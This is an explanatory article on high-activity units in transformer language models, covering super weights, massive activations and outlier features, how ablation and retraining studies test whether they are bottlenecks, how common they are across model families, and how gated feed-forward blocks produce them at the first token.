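# High-activity units in language models: bottlenecks or a normal part of the computation?

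## What is a high-activity unit, and what would make it a bottleneck?

High-activity units are the few parts of a language model that hold, or directly produce, numbers far larger than those around them. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text, and most current ones use a design called the transformer. As a transformer reads a passage, it computes millions of intermediate numbers, called activations, using billions of fixed numbers, called weights or parameters, that it learned in training. In most transformers that researchers have examined, a few activations are thousands of times larger than the typical one.

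Some of these units have a much larger effect than their number would suggest. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set a single weight to zero in Llama-7B, an open model from Meta with about seven billion weights. Given the words "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model put the probability of "cold" at 81.4%. Without the weight, the most likely next word was "the", at 9.0%, and the model's longer completions were gibberish. Its average score on a set of standard tests fell from 70% to 35%. Removing the 7,000 largest other weights instead, some of them larger than that one, lowered the average by less than one point.

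Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found a similar effect with activations. Setting four of them to zero in LLaMA2-7B ruined its predictions, but setting the same four to their average values changed almost nothing. So a trained model can depend completely on a number that hardly varies, and it is not obvious whether "bottleneck" is the right word for that number.

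### The parts of a transformer

The model's input is a series of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. LLaMA2-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. It does this by reducing the loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is that probability.

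Perplexity is the exponential of that average, and lower is better. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, explain it as a weighted count of the options open at each step. In their example, a language has only three words, red, blue and green. A model that gives each word a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3 on any text. A model that gives red 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89 on the text "red red red red blue", because it gives four of the five words a high probability. When Yu and colleagues removed the weight from Llama-7B, its perplexity on a standard set of Wikipedia articles rose from 5.67 to 1,211, or from roughly six options per token to twelve hundred.

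Perplexity and test scores do not always change together. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* gives an example from OLMo-7B, another open model.

A 2026 replication of the work by Yu and colleagues zeroed the model's critical weights. Perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but accuracy on a multiple-choice science test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, so a model may still rank four fixed answers tolerably well when it can no longer write.

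Inside the network, each token is a vector, a list of numbers. In LLaMA2-7B the list has 4,096 entries, or channels. The vector passes through 32 layers, each with an attention block followed by a feed-forward block. A block does not replace the vector. It computes something from it and adds the result:

h′ = h + F(norm(h))

Here h is the vector before the block, F is the block's computation and h′ is the vector after it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel between layers. A block's output stays in the stream unless a later block cancels it, so a very large number from an early layer can persist through most of the network.

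The term norm(h) stands for normalisation, which rescales the vector to a standard length before the block receives it. The Llama models use a version called RMSNorm, √d · h/‖h‖, where d is the number of channels and ‖h‖ is the length of the vector. For example, if one of 4,096 channels holds 2,000 and all the others hold 0.2, rescaling makes the large channel about 64 and each of the others about 0.006. If the large channel is set to zero before rescaling, each of the others becomes about 1, more than 150 times as large as before, so changing one channel changes every number the next block receives.

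Attention moves information between tokens. An attention block has several heads, and each head computes three shorter vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares a token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, which gives a score s for each. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The head's output is the average of the values under these weights. The weights always add up to one, so the head must distribute the full weight across tokens even when no earlier token is relevant. Much of it then goes to the first token or a punctuation mark, regardless of what that token means. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. The largest activations tend to occur at the same tokens.

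The feed-forward block works on each token separately. It expands the normalised vector into a list that is typically three or four times as long, and each entry is the activation of one neuron. A last matrix, the down-projection, brings the list back to the size of the stream. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the block's output as a sum, Σ nᵤwᵤ, in which each neuron's activation nᵤ multiplies that neuron's fixed weight vector wᵤ. All these contributions are added to the same stream, which makes it hard to trace later behaviour back to one neuron (*Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, 2026). After the last layer, a final matrix and another softmax turn the stream into probabilities for the next token.

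### Activations, channels, neurons and weights

Papers differ in what they call a "neuron". *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) notes that the word can mean one dimension of any activation vector, but studies only the neurons inside feed-forward blocks. Ferrando and colleagues use "neuron" only for a value that comes out of a non-linear function, and "unit" or "dimension" for other values. In its broadest sense, a unit is any single numbered part of a network that a researcher can remove or alter.

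Two findings about channel 2533 in LLaMA2-7B show why the kind of unit matters. Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations, their term for values above 100 and around 1,000 or more times the median, in channels 1415 and 2533 from the second layer onwards. Yu and colleagues found the model's critical weight, which they call a super weight, in the second layer's down-projection, where it connects neuron 7890 to channel 2533.

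| Kind of unit | Example in LLaMA2-7B | What setting it to zero removes |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | Channel 2533 at the first token, after the second layer | One number at one token |
| Channel | Channel 2533 after the second layer | The numbers in that channel at every token |
| Neuron | Neuron 7890 in the second feed-forward block | What the neuron adds to all 4,096 channels, at every token |
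| Weight | The connection from neuron 7890 to channel 2533 | What the neuron adds to that one channel, at every token |

These removals overlap but are not interchangeable. When Yu and colleagues removed the super weight from Llama-7B and then restored the large activation by hand, they recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy. Removing the weight must therefore have done other damage too, presumably through the loss of its smaller effects on other tokens.

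Other channels have large activations at many tokens. Researchers call these outlier features, and they are easy to confuse with massive activations, which occur at very few tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues counted 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none of them was a channel with massive activations, so we can learn little about either phenomenon from an experiment on the other.

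Size alone also does not identify a critical unit. The fact that the 7,000 large weights could be removed from Llama-7B with little harm suggests this. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* reports five more models in which zeroing weights chosen for their magnitude had no measurable effect.

### What "bottleneck" can mean

Elhage and colleagues used the term "bottleneck activations" for the residual stream as a whole because of its limited capacity. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has channels, and everything those layers pass on has to fit through the stream. Calling a single unit a "bottleneck" can mean at least three other things, and each needs a different kind of experiment to test.

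The simplest bottleneck claim is that the unit is a single point of failure, so the trained model collapses without it. Researchers test this by ablation, in which they remove the unit or replace its value and then measure perplexity. A careful test also removes an equal number of ordinary units, as Sun, Chen and colleagues did, to check that the damage is specific to the high-activity unit. The claim is false for that model if perplexity barely changes. If perplexity rises enormously, the claim holds, but only for the replacement value used. Zero, for example, may be a value that the unit never takes in normal operation, so part of the harm may come from giving later layers inputs that never occurred in training.

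A collapse does not prove that the unit is irreplaceable, either. The forum post *Superweight Surgery* describes deleting the super weight from OLMo-1B and then training a small patch to one row of the matrix. The patch recovered around 93% of the lost performance without relearning the original weight.

A stronger claim is that information that varies between texts must pass through the unit. Mean ablation tests this by fixing the unit at its average over many texts, which removes its variation but keeps its usual level. If the model performs as well as before, its performance did not depend on that variation, at least on the texts tested. Researchers can also copy the unit's value from a run on one text into a run on another, which is called patching. If the output shifts towards the output for the first text, the unit carries information about that text. Patching and ablation can disagree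 at the same site. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) derives such a mismatch in an idealised model and shows one in a small trained network. Massive activations vary little relative to their size, which suggests they carry little information about the particular text. The largest one in LLaMA2-7B averages 2,557 across 100 texts, with a standard deviation of 141.

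The strongest claim is that nobody could train a comparable model without the unit. Ablation cannot settle this, because the remaining weights were trained with the unit present. Testing the claim requires changing the design, training again on the same data and comparing the results. An equally good model without the unit would refute the claim, but a failed attempt would support it only weakly, since another design might have worked. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trained a series of Llama-style models with seven billion parameters from scratch. The largest activation was 3,818 in their standard model and 92 in a version with different normalisation, with perplexities of 10.1 and 10.0 respectively.

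A television's power supply satisfies the first claim but not the other two. Unplugging the set makes the picture disappear, but the supply carries no information about the programme, so a generator with the same steady voltage would give the same picture. A manufacturer can also build a set that runs on batteries. The aerial cable does carry the programme, so replacing the broadcast with a constant signal would leave nothing to watch.

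The retraining experiments show that a model can do without large activations, but not that it can do without the function they served. In the low-activation model of Sun, Canziani and colleagues, attention sinks were almost as common as in the standard one. Sun, Chen and colleagues got rid of massive activations in a small GPT-2 model by giving each attention head an extra learned key and value, which supplied a constant directly.

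### Weak point, useful device or by-product

Researchers draw different but partly compatible conclusions from these findings. A quirk of the model's design could produce large activations that later layers come to depend on, which would give the finished model a weak point.

The argument that a model has a dangerous weak point starts with its collapse when one weight among seven billion is removed. A storage fault or a careless modification might cause the same collapse. Apple's *The Super Weight*, a plain-language account of the work by Yu and colleagues, emphasizes the risk from compression, which stores weights with fewer digits and can distort the ones that matter most. Large activations may also harm performance when the model is working normally. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), a token that carries them keeps nearly the same internal state whatever the input,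 and reducing that rigidity improved results on several tasks. The danger from compression is easy to avoid, though, because Yu and colleagues found at most six super weights in any model they examined, and storing so few numbers exactly takes almost no extra memory.

Others see massive activations as something useful that the model has learned. Sun, Chen and colleagues compare them to the constant b in the equation y = Wx + b. They describe them as an implicit bias term, which the model adds to its computation although no parameter was set aside for it. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, report that as these activations grow during training, the model's accuracy under adversarial changes to its token vectors also rises. This is suggestive, but the correlation does not establish that the activations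 cause the improvement.

Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, tested more directly whether large activations arise because the residual stream has to serve as both scratchpad and final answer. If they do, a separate stream for the answer should make them unnecessary. In models with 160 million and 290 million parameters, an outlier channel reappeared in the answer stream, concentrated on the first token, and Vemula takes this as evidence that the model needs one. But the study's comparison model, which had normalised queries and keys, complicates that conclusion because it showed almost no concentration on the first token and predicted text about equally well.

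That result fits better with the view that large activations are a by-product of design choices. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trace them largely to the pre-norm design, which normalises the input to each block but doesn't limit what the block adds to the stream. They found that changing this suppresses the activations without worsening perplexity. Their evidence is the strongest of the three on whether a model must have these units, because they retrained models at a realistic size. It is weaker on whether the alternatives match the original design in ways perplexity does not measure, such as stability in longer training runs or resistance to hostile inputs.

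## Where do massive activations appear, and in which models?

Most language models that researchers have measured contain massive activations, usually in a few fixed channels and at the first token of the text. Sun, Chen and colleagues apply their two thresholds, 100 and about 1,000 times the median, within one hidden state, which is the full set of numbers that a layer outputs for a text:

|hᵢ| > 100 and |hᵢ| ≳ 1,000 × median(|h|)

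Here h is the hidden state and hᵢ is one activation in it. Magnitude means absolute value, so large negative activations count too.

In a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, the two largest activations were about 2,622 and 1,547, while the median was 0.2. Each layer of this model produces about 40,000 activations for a short sentence, and at most four of them were massive. The table includes the same measurements for LLaMA2-13B and Mixtral-8x7B.

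| Model | Two largest activations | Median | Channels | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 and 1,547 | 0.2 | 1415 and 2533 | The first token, and the first full stop or newline |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 and 781 | 0.4 | 2100 and 4743 | The first token |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 and 5,296 | 0.3 | 2070 and 3398 | The first token, punctuation, and some words such as "and" and "of" |

The cut-off for massive activations is a convention. Sun, Chen and colleagues did not count the fifth-largest activation in LLaMA2-7B, which was 157. That is above 100 but only about 800 times the median. The exact cut-off hardly matters in LLaMA2-13B, where the second-largest activation was 781 and the third-largest was 51.

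Some later papers use the term more loosely. In *Which the Eye Fears*, Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026) count a channel as massive if any of its values exceeds five times the median. A model can have massive activations under this definition but not under the 2024 one, so estimates of how common they are can only be compared between studies that use the same definition. The two broadest surveys, by Owen and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, both use the 2024 thresholds.

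### Layers and tokens

Massive activations usually appear suddenly, stay almost constant through most of the network and shrink near the end. Sun, Chen and colleagues ran several models on 100 texts of 4,096 tokens each. In LLaMA2-7B the large values first appeared in the output of layer 2 and lasted until layer 30 of 32. In LLaMA2-13B they first appeared at layer 4 of 40.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced the rise and fall of massive activations to individual blocks. Of the 64 blocks in LLaMA2-7B, block 4, the feed-forward block of layer 2, adds the large values to the residual stream. Block 62 cancels them by adding values of about the same size with the opposite sign. The blocks in between typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the same channels, so the original values remain in the stream. In Qwen3-8B, the rise comes later, at block 14 of 72, and the fall at blocks 70 and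 72.

Not every model has this plateau. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) found in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* that the values keep growing with depth in several of Google's Gemma models. These models normalise the output of each block as well as its input, which might explain the difference. In Falcon-2-11B, the values rise in several steps through the middle layers.

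Massive activations appear most reliably at the first token. Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed each vocabulary item at the start of the input in seven Llama and Qwen models. Depending on the model, 98.4% to 99.9% of the items became spike tokens (tokens that carry massive activations), including 31,887 of 32,000 in LLaMA2-7B. The few exceptions were mainly rare characters from scripts with little training text, whose vectors had barely changed during training. The same items rarely became spike tokens at later positions, so the cause must be mostly the token's position, not its meaning.

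Models differ more in which later tokens have massive activations. LLaMA2-13B and GPT-2 have them only at the first token. LLaMA2-7B also has them at the first full stop or newline, so a text with neither contains two massive activations instead of four. A larger group of models, including LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B and Phi-2, also has them at other punctuation and at words that carry little meaning, such as "and" or "from". LLaMA2-70B also has them at some digits, for example in dates.

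Massive activations sometimes appear on meaningful words too. Owen and colleagues found them on words such as "polished", "mass" and "cold" in two Gemma 3 models and Falcon-7B. The channels are more predictable than the tokens, because every model in these studies had its massive activations in a small, fixed set of channels.

Training a model further for use as a chatbot changes its massive activations little. Sun, Chen and colleagues compared the chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral models with the originals and found massive activations of similar size in mostly the same places. The exception was Mixtral-8x7B, whose chat version no longer had them at newlines.

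### The difference from outlier features

Sun, Chen and colleagues checked two Llama 2 models and found no overlap between the massive-activation channels and outlier features, which are channels that are large at many tokens. They used an earlier definition by Tim Dettmers and colleagues. A channel qualifies as an outlier feature if its magnitude exceeds 6 in more than 25% of layers and at more than 6% of tokens, in more than 90 of 100 texts.

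The lack of overlap follows partly from this definition. In a text of 4,096 tokens, 6% is about 246 tokens, while LLaMA2-7B has massive activations at only two, so a channel could never qualify through its massive activations alone. The test also shows that the channels with massive activations are not even moderately large at enough other tokens to qualify; channel 2533, for example, has ordinary values at almost every token.

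Fahradyan and colleagues use the term "massive activations" more loosely, for activations they report at every token in the Pythia, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 models. In the 2024 terminology, a channel that is large at every token is closer to an outlier feature, and results about it may not apply to the rare spikes at the first token.

### How common they are

Owen and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Microsoft's Phi-4. They ran each model with and without the beginning-of-sequence token, a special marker placed before the text. Massive activations appeared in 17 of the models with the token and in 14 without it.

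OLMo-2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, was the exception in both conditions. Its predecessor, OLMo-7B, did have massive activations. The difference is probably due to normalisation, since the low-activation model that Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained used a normalisation method they credit to the OLMo developers. OLMo-2-7B also performs well, with a perplexity of 5.76 on Wikipedia text, compared with 7.14 for OLMo-7B.

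Three models, Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, lost their massive activations when the marker was missing, and they also became much worse at predicting text. The perplexity of Gemma-2-9B rose from 6.4 to 122.6, while that of LLaMA2-7B stayed at 5.1. Losing the activations could have caused this, but so could other effects of the unfamiliar input that a missing marker creates. Gemma-3-12B kept massive activations without the marker, although smaller ones, and its perplexity still rose from 5.5 to 14.4. The comparison shows that a survey can miss massive activations if it feeds a model text in the wrong format.

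In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran 24 models with downloadable weights, including newer ones such as Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, released in 2026, on 5,000 texts (about 19.5 million tokens). They report that 20 of the models meet the 2024 definition, but the true number may be lower, because their figures clearly support only 18. They list Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3.5-27B as passing, although by their published medians the peaks are only about 59 and 742 times the median, respectively.

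Qwen2.5-1.5B failed because its largest activation, 7,968, was only 574 times the median of 13.9 at that token. The other three models that failed were Qwen3.5 models with unusually small largest activations of 122, 132 and 956. By contrast, the largest activation was 696,320 in Gemma-3-27B and 43,008 in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

Model size explains only a little of this range. Within a family, larger models usually have larger peaks, and Fahradyan and colleagues saw the same trend in their models. Differences between families are much greater, and peaks do not consistently rise or fall in newer generations. They grew from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 and from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, but fell sharply in Qwen3.5.

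Chen and colleagues also compared ordinary models with mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many alternative feed-forward blocks. At similar total size, the mixture-of-experts model's peak activation was 23 times lower in Qwen3 and 14 times lower in Qwen3.5. These results come from only two pairs of models, whose training may have differed in other ways.

### Models with two kinds of attention

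Qwen3.5 also differs from earlier Qwen models in its attention. Full attention compares each token with every earlier one, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention needs less computation because it compresses the earlier text into a fixed-size summary, but this makes the model worse at recalling details. Hybrid models combine the two, with a full-attention layer after every few linear ones.

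In *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied how this changes the pattern over depth. For each text, they identified the token that received the most attention and tracked its largest activation across layers. They began with models of 340 million and 1.3 billion parameters that used five kinds of linear attention.

These models had a separate spike before each full-attention layer instead of one long plateau. When one layer in twelve used full attention, the peak among the preceding linear layers fell in the last one in at least 99.4% of cases, averaged over five kinds of text. A layer picked at random would match the peak 9.1% of the time. Ordinary tokens often peaked there too, but much less strongly. In one 1.3-billion-parameter model, the attention sink's peak was typically about eight times its highest earlier value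 in that stretch of layers, compared with 1.2 times for ordinary tokens.

Using full attention in more layers made the activations drop less between spikes. In the same model, the average value between two spikes was 18% of the lower spike when one layer in twelve used full attention, and 78% when one in three did. A model with full attention in every layer had the usual plateau.

Su and colleagues then trained small models with a single full-attention layer, placed at layer 4, 12 or 20. The spike moved with that layer, although it was weak at layer 4. This is better evidence than a survey can give, because the models differed only in where that layer was. It shows that the location of the large values depends on the network's design, not on a particular depth.

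The same pattern occurred in 12 public hybrid models with 1.2 billion to 397 billion parameters. But Su and colleagues tracked the largest value whatever its size, so a spike in their study is not necessarily massive by the 2024 definition. Between spikes, the largest value averaged only 14 to 24 in the Qwen3.5 models and 38 to 51 in Kimi Linear, compared with 245 to 413 in Nvidia's Nemotron-H. The low values in Qwen3.5 agree with the small peaks that Chen and colleagues measured. They may be low partly because Qwen3.5 has gates that scale the output of its full-attention layers. Adding such gates to a small hybrid model greatly reduced its spikes.

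### Image models

Massive activations also appear in image models. Sun, Chen and colleagues found them in versions of CLIP and DINOv2, two transformers that process images, but not in a third, MAE. They occurred in fixed channels, as in language models, but at patches that varied from image to image. *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports them in every layer of transformers that generate images, at several model sizes.

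### What prevalence can and cannot show

Massive activations appear in too many models to be an accident of one training run. However, many of these models share a design or even a history, so there are fewer independent observations than models. Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, for example, are closer to one observation than two, because both have massive activations in channel 2070, and Sun, Chen and colleagues suggest that Mistral may have built the second model from the first.

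The prevalence of massive activations also doesn't show that models need them. Nearly all models might have them only because nearly all developers chose similar normalisation, and OLMo-2-7B works without any. Prevalence also doesn't show that the activations are harmless or that they matter equally in every model. GPT-2 and LLaMA2-7B both have activations that meet the definition, but when Owen and colleagues set these to zero, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 30.4 to 30.6 for GPT-2 and from 5.1 to almost 9,000 for LLaMA2-7B.

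## How does a model produce a massive activation?

In most models that researchers have traced, one or two feed-forward blocks near the start of the network produce the massive activations. Each block multiplies two numbers that are both large for the first token and small for nearly every other token, and adds the product to the residual stream. The large value stays in the stream until a block near the end cancels it.

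### Writing, carrying and cancelling

Because every block adds its output to the stream, the vector after block i is the token's starting vector plus everything the blocks have added so far:

hᵢ₊₁ = h₁ + F₁(norm(h₁)) + F₂(norm(h₂)) + … + Fᵢ(norm(hᵢ))

In the large channels of LLaMA2-7B, only the terms from blocks 4 and 62 matter, and they nearly cancel.

In *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2025) measured the length of the whole vector rather than the values of single channels. For first tokens in LLaMA2-7B, the average length rose from 3.49 before the feed-forward block of layer 2 to 932.25 after it. Among all vectors longer than 500, collected from every layer over 1,000 passages of Wikipedia text, the average angle between two vectors was only 3.1 degrees. The block therefore adds almost the same vector regardless of the text, which is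 why the same few channels are large every time.

To explain the cancellation, Wang and colleagues approximate what a late layer adds by a matrix R, so that the layer turns h into h + Rh. The result is small only if Rh is close to −h. This makes h roughly an eigenvector of R with a negative eigenvalue, which means that R reverses h and may change its length. They found such an eigenvector in layer 31 of LLaMA2-7B, which contains block 62. However, the real block receives h only after normalisation, which removes the vector's overall size. The block's nearly fixed output can presumably cancel the value only because the value is also nearly fixed.

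Feed-forward blocks write the large values in the Llama and Qwen models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced, but attention blocks sometimes cancel them. In Qwen3-14B, an attention block, number 79 of 80, does this. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* reports that large values appear again at the first token in the last two layers, but doesn't explain why. Those large values may be the outputs that cancel the earlier ones, since a block has to output a large value to cancel one. In Qwen3-8B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues also found the cancellation in the last two layers.

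### How a feed-forward block amplifies one direction

Most recent language models use a gated feed-forward block:

F(x) = W_down ( SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x )

Here x is the normalised vector, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and moves large negative ones close to zero. For example, it turns 5 into 4.97 and −5 into −0.03.

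Each neuron i has two lists of input weights, gᵢ and uᵢ, and its activation is SiLU(gᵢ·x) times uᵢ·x. Because the input x appears in both factors, doubling it roughly quadruples the activation when both dot products are positive and fairly large. In an older feed-forward block without a gate, each neuron has only one dot product, so its activation grows roughly in proportion to its input.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues compared the gate values before and after SiLU in LLaMA2-7B, using 1,024 sentences. For spike tokens, the function changed neither the direction nor the length of the list very much. They therefore replaced SiLU(z) with z. If wₖᵢ is the down-projection weight from neuron i to channel k, the block's output in channel k becomes

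Fₖ(x) ≈ Σᵢ wₖᵢ (gᵢ·x)(uᵢ·x) = xᵀUₖx, with Uₖ = Σᵢ wₖᵢ gᵢuᵢᵀ

This is a quadratic form, a sum of products of pairs of entries of x. Swapping the two entries in a pair does not change their product, so the symmetric matrix Sₖ = ½(Uₖ + Uₖᵀ) gives the same output as Uₖ. A symmetric matrix has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors sⱼ of length one, with eigenvalues λⱼ, which allows a simpler form:

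Fₖ(x) ≈ xᵀSₖx = Σⱼ λⱼ (sⱼ·x)²

In an ordinary channel, no single eigenvalue stands out. In a channel with massive activations, one eigenvalue λ is far larger than all the others, so its term accounts for nearly the whole sum. Call its eigenvector s. Normalisation gives x the length √d, where d is the number of channels, and s has length one, so s·x = √d cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. The output is then

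Fₖ(x) ≈ λ (s·x)² = λ d cos²θ

In LLaMA2-7B, d is 4,096, so cos²θ averages 1/4,096 for a vector in a random direction, and the output is around λ. A vector at 60 degrees to s has a cosine of 0.5, which gives an output of 1,024 times λ. Partial alignment with s is therefore enough to produce an extreme value, while most tokens produce almost no output.

The large channels in LLaMA2-7B have nearly the same direction s, so a token that aligns with it makes them all large at once. The ratio between two channels is roughly the ratio of their eigenvalues. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found matrices of this kind only in the blocks that write or cancel massive activations. These matrices arise where the down-projection has unusually large entries, including the super weights, and the same neuron's gᵢ and uᵢ are nearly parallel, which makes the neuron's activation close to a square.

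The gated design makes this amplification efficient but isn't necessary for it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained otherwise similar models with different feed-forward blocks. The largest activation was 3,818 with the gated block, 3,369 with an older ungated block based on the GELU function, 688 with a purely linear block, and 637 in a model with only attention blocks. In the last two models, the large values built up gradually over several layers. The quadratic form therefore explains how gated models make the jump in one step, but not why large values arise at all.

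### A single input channel

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, object that the approximation SiLU(z) ≈ z holds for few models. They repeated the comparison in six models and found the approximation roughly valid only in LLaMA2-7B. They also propose a simpler trigger for massive activations, a single channel in the input to the feed-forward block.

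The main example is LLaMA-3.2-1B, which has 2,048 channels. Its inputs were sequences of five tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, so that meaning could not affect the result. In one sequence the first token was the Czech word "stejně". At the input to the feed-forward block of layer 2, this token had a value of 8.807 in channel 894 and values below 2 in magnitude in every other channel. The other four tokens had ordinary values in channel 894, between −0.763 and 1.029. Only the first token had massive activations at the block's output. These reach about 400 in this model.

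To see how 8.8 becomes 400, let c be the value of channel 894 and hold the other channels fixed. Let aⱼ and bⱼ be the gate and up weights that connect this channel to neuron j. When c is large and positive, the neuron's gate value is about c·aⱼ if aⱼ is positive, and SiLU reduces it to almost zero if aⱼ is negative. The other factor is about c·bⱼ. Neuron j's activation is therefore close to c²aⱼbⱼ or to zero, and the whole block's output approaches

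F(x) ≈ c² Σⱼ αⱼωⱼ

Here ωⱼ is column j of the down-projection, rescaled to length one. It gives the direction of neuron j's contribution to the stream. The coefficient αⱼ is aⱼbⱼ times the column's original length if aⱼ is positive, and zero otherwise.

For channel 894, one of the 8,192 coefficients accounts for 99.98% of the sum of their squares. It belongs to neuron 1417, whose column has nearly all its weight in a few channels, in the same pattern as the massive activations. The angle between the predicted output and that column is about 0.3 degrees. No other input channel has such concentrated coefficients. Squaring c widens the gap between tokens, since 8.8² is about 78, while the largest value among the other four tokens, 1.029, gives about 1.1. An output of 400 then requires multiplying c² by only about 5.

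The channel that triggers the massive activation thus has only a moderately large value, 8.8, which is far below the threshold of 100. A researcher who searched for the largest values in the network would find the channels that the block writes to and miss this one.

Mao and colleagues tested the trigger with artificial inputs, filling all 2,048 channels with random numbers. Moving the largest number into channel 894 produced massive activations, but moving it into channel 0 or channel 1742 did not. When they drew the numbers from distributions with larger extremes, the peak output rose from about 40 to about 400. A large value in channel 894 is therefore enough to trigger a massive activation, even in a vector that resembles no real token.

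Another of their experiments suggests that a large value in channel 894 is not always needed. They gave the same model ten ordinary sentences and overwrote the channel at the first token only. With the channel at its usual value of 8.81, the first token received 89% of the attention in the next layer, an effect that normally accompanies massive activations. It still received about 89% when they set the channel to zero or −2.5. The share fell to about 46% only at −7.5 and below. If the output depended on c² alone, setting the channel to zero should have removed the effect. But a neuron's gate value adds up contributions from all the channels, so the others may keep the gate open until channel 894 is negative enough to outweigh them.

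The table gives the results for all six models. The last two columns compare the gate values at the first token before and after SiLU, and both would be 1 if SiLU left those values unchanged.

| Model | Layer | Trigger channel | Sign of the trigger | Main neurons | Cosine | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2 | 310 | Positive | 7890, 10411 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 2 | 717 | Positive | 198, 2427 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
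| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | 894 | Positive | 1417 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 3 | 2 | Negative | 0, 2 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| QwQ-32B | 5 | 4626 | Negative | 1368, 11696 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2 | 1395 | Negative | 3295, 3750, 5601 | 0.23 | 0.16 |

The low figures for the two Qwen-based models at the bottom rule out the approximation for the list as a whole. They are weaker evidence against the quadratic account, because the list covers thousands of neurons and only a few of them matter for the large channels. If those few have strongly positive gate values, SiLU leaves the values almost unchanged and the square remains. The formula of Mao and colleagues contains a square for the same reason.

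The two accounts differ on whether the sign of the input matters. A pure quadratic form gives the same output for x and −x, but the gated block does not, because SiLU maps large negative values to nearly zero. The massive activations were present with channel 894 at +25 and gone with it at −25. One account also describes the trigger as a direction s that could involve every channel, while the other describes it as one channel, which is the special case where s points along a single coordinate. Measuring how much of s lies in channel 310 would show whether this case holds for LLaMA2-7B, whose weights are published.

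### Why the first token sets it off

Nearly every vocabulary item becomes a spike token when it comes first, so something about the first position must turn very different vectors towards the same trigger. The explanation lies in attention. A head's output is an average of value vectors, and the first token can attend only to itself. The softmax of a single score is 1 whatever the score, so each head returns the token's own value vector. Adding up the heads gives

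F_attn(x₁) = Σ W_O W_V x₁ = Mx₁

where W_V makes the value vector, W_O converts a head's output back to the size of the stream, and M is one fixed matrix. For this token the attention block is just a linear map, the same in every text. Later tokens receive a mixture that depends on what came before them. Training can therefore shape M so that it turns first tokens towards the trigger direction, as Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue.

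Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, add that mixing also shortens a vector. Suppose that every value vector has length one and that the dot product of two different ones averages ρ. If a head gives token j the weight pⱼ, the expected squared length of its output is

ρ + (1 − ρ) Σⱼ pⱼ²

The first token has a single weight of 1, so the result is 1. With ρ = 0.5 and equal weights on four tokens, it is 0.625. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the measured length was 0.87 at the first token, 0.82 at the second and 0.59 at the 65th. In Llama-3.2-1B, though, the lengths at the first two tokens were 1.04 and 1.03, too close to separate a spike token from an ordinary one. Direction probably matters more than length. Peng and colleagues also find that the direction of an unmixed output varies less from text to text.

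*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) identified the neurons involved in producing massive activations in LLaMA2-7B. In the model's first layer, a token's query is nearly perpendicular to its own key, so tokens tend to attend to other tokens rather than themselves. The first token can attend only to itself, which distinguishes it from later tokens. The gate value of neuron 912 in the first feed-forward block then perfectly separates first tokens from later ones. In layer 2, neurons 7890 and 10411 add the large values. Setting such neurons to zero greatly reduced the length of the first token's vector.

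Mao and colleagues found the same two neurons by a different method, using the weights attached to the trigger channel. One of them, neuron 7890, also has the super weight. In Llama 3, Yona and colleagues identified neurons 198 and 2427, the same pair that Mao and colleagues list for a DeepSeek model built on Llama.

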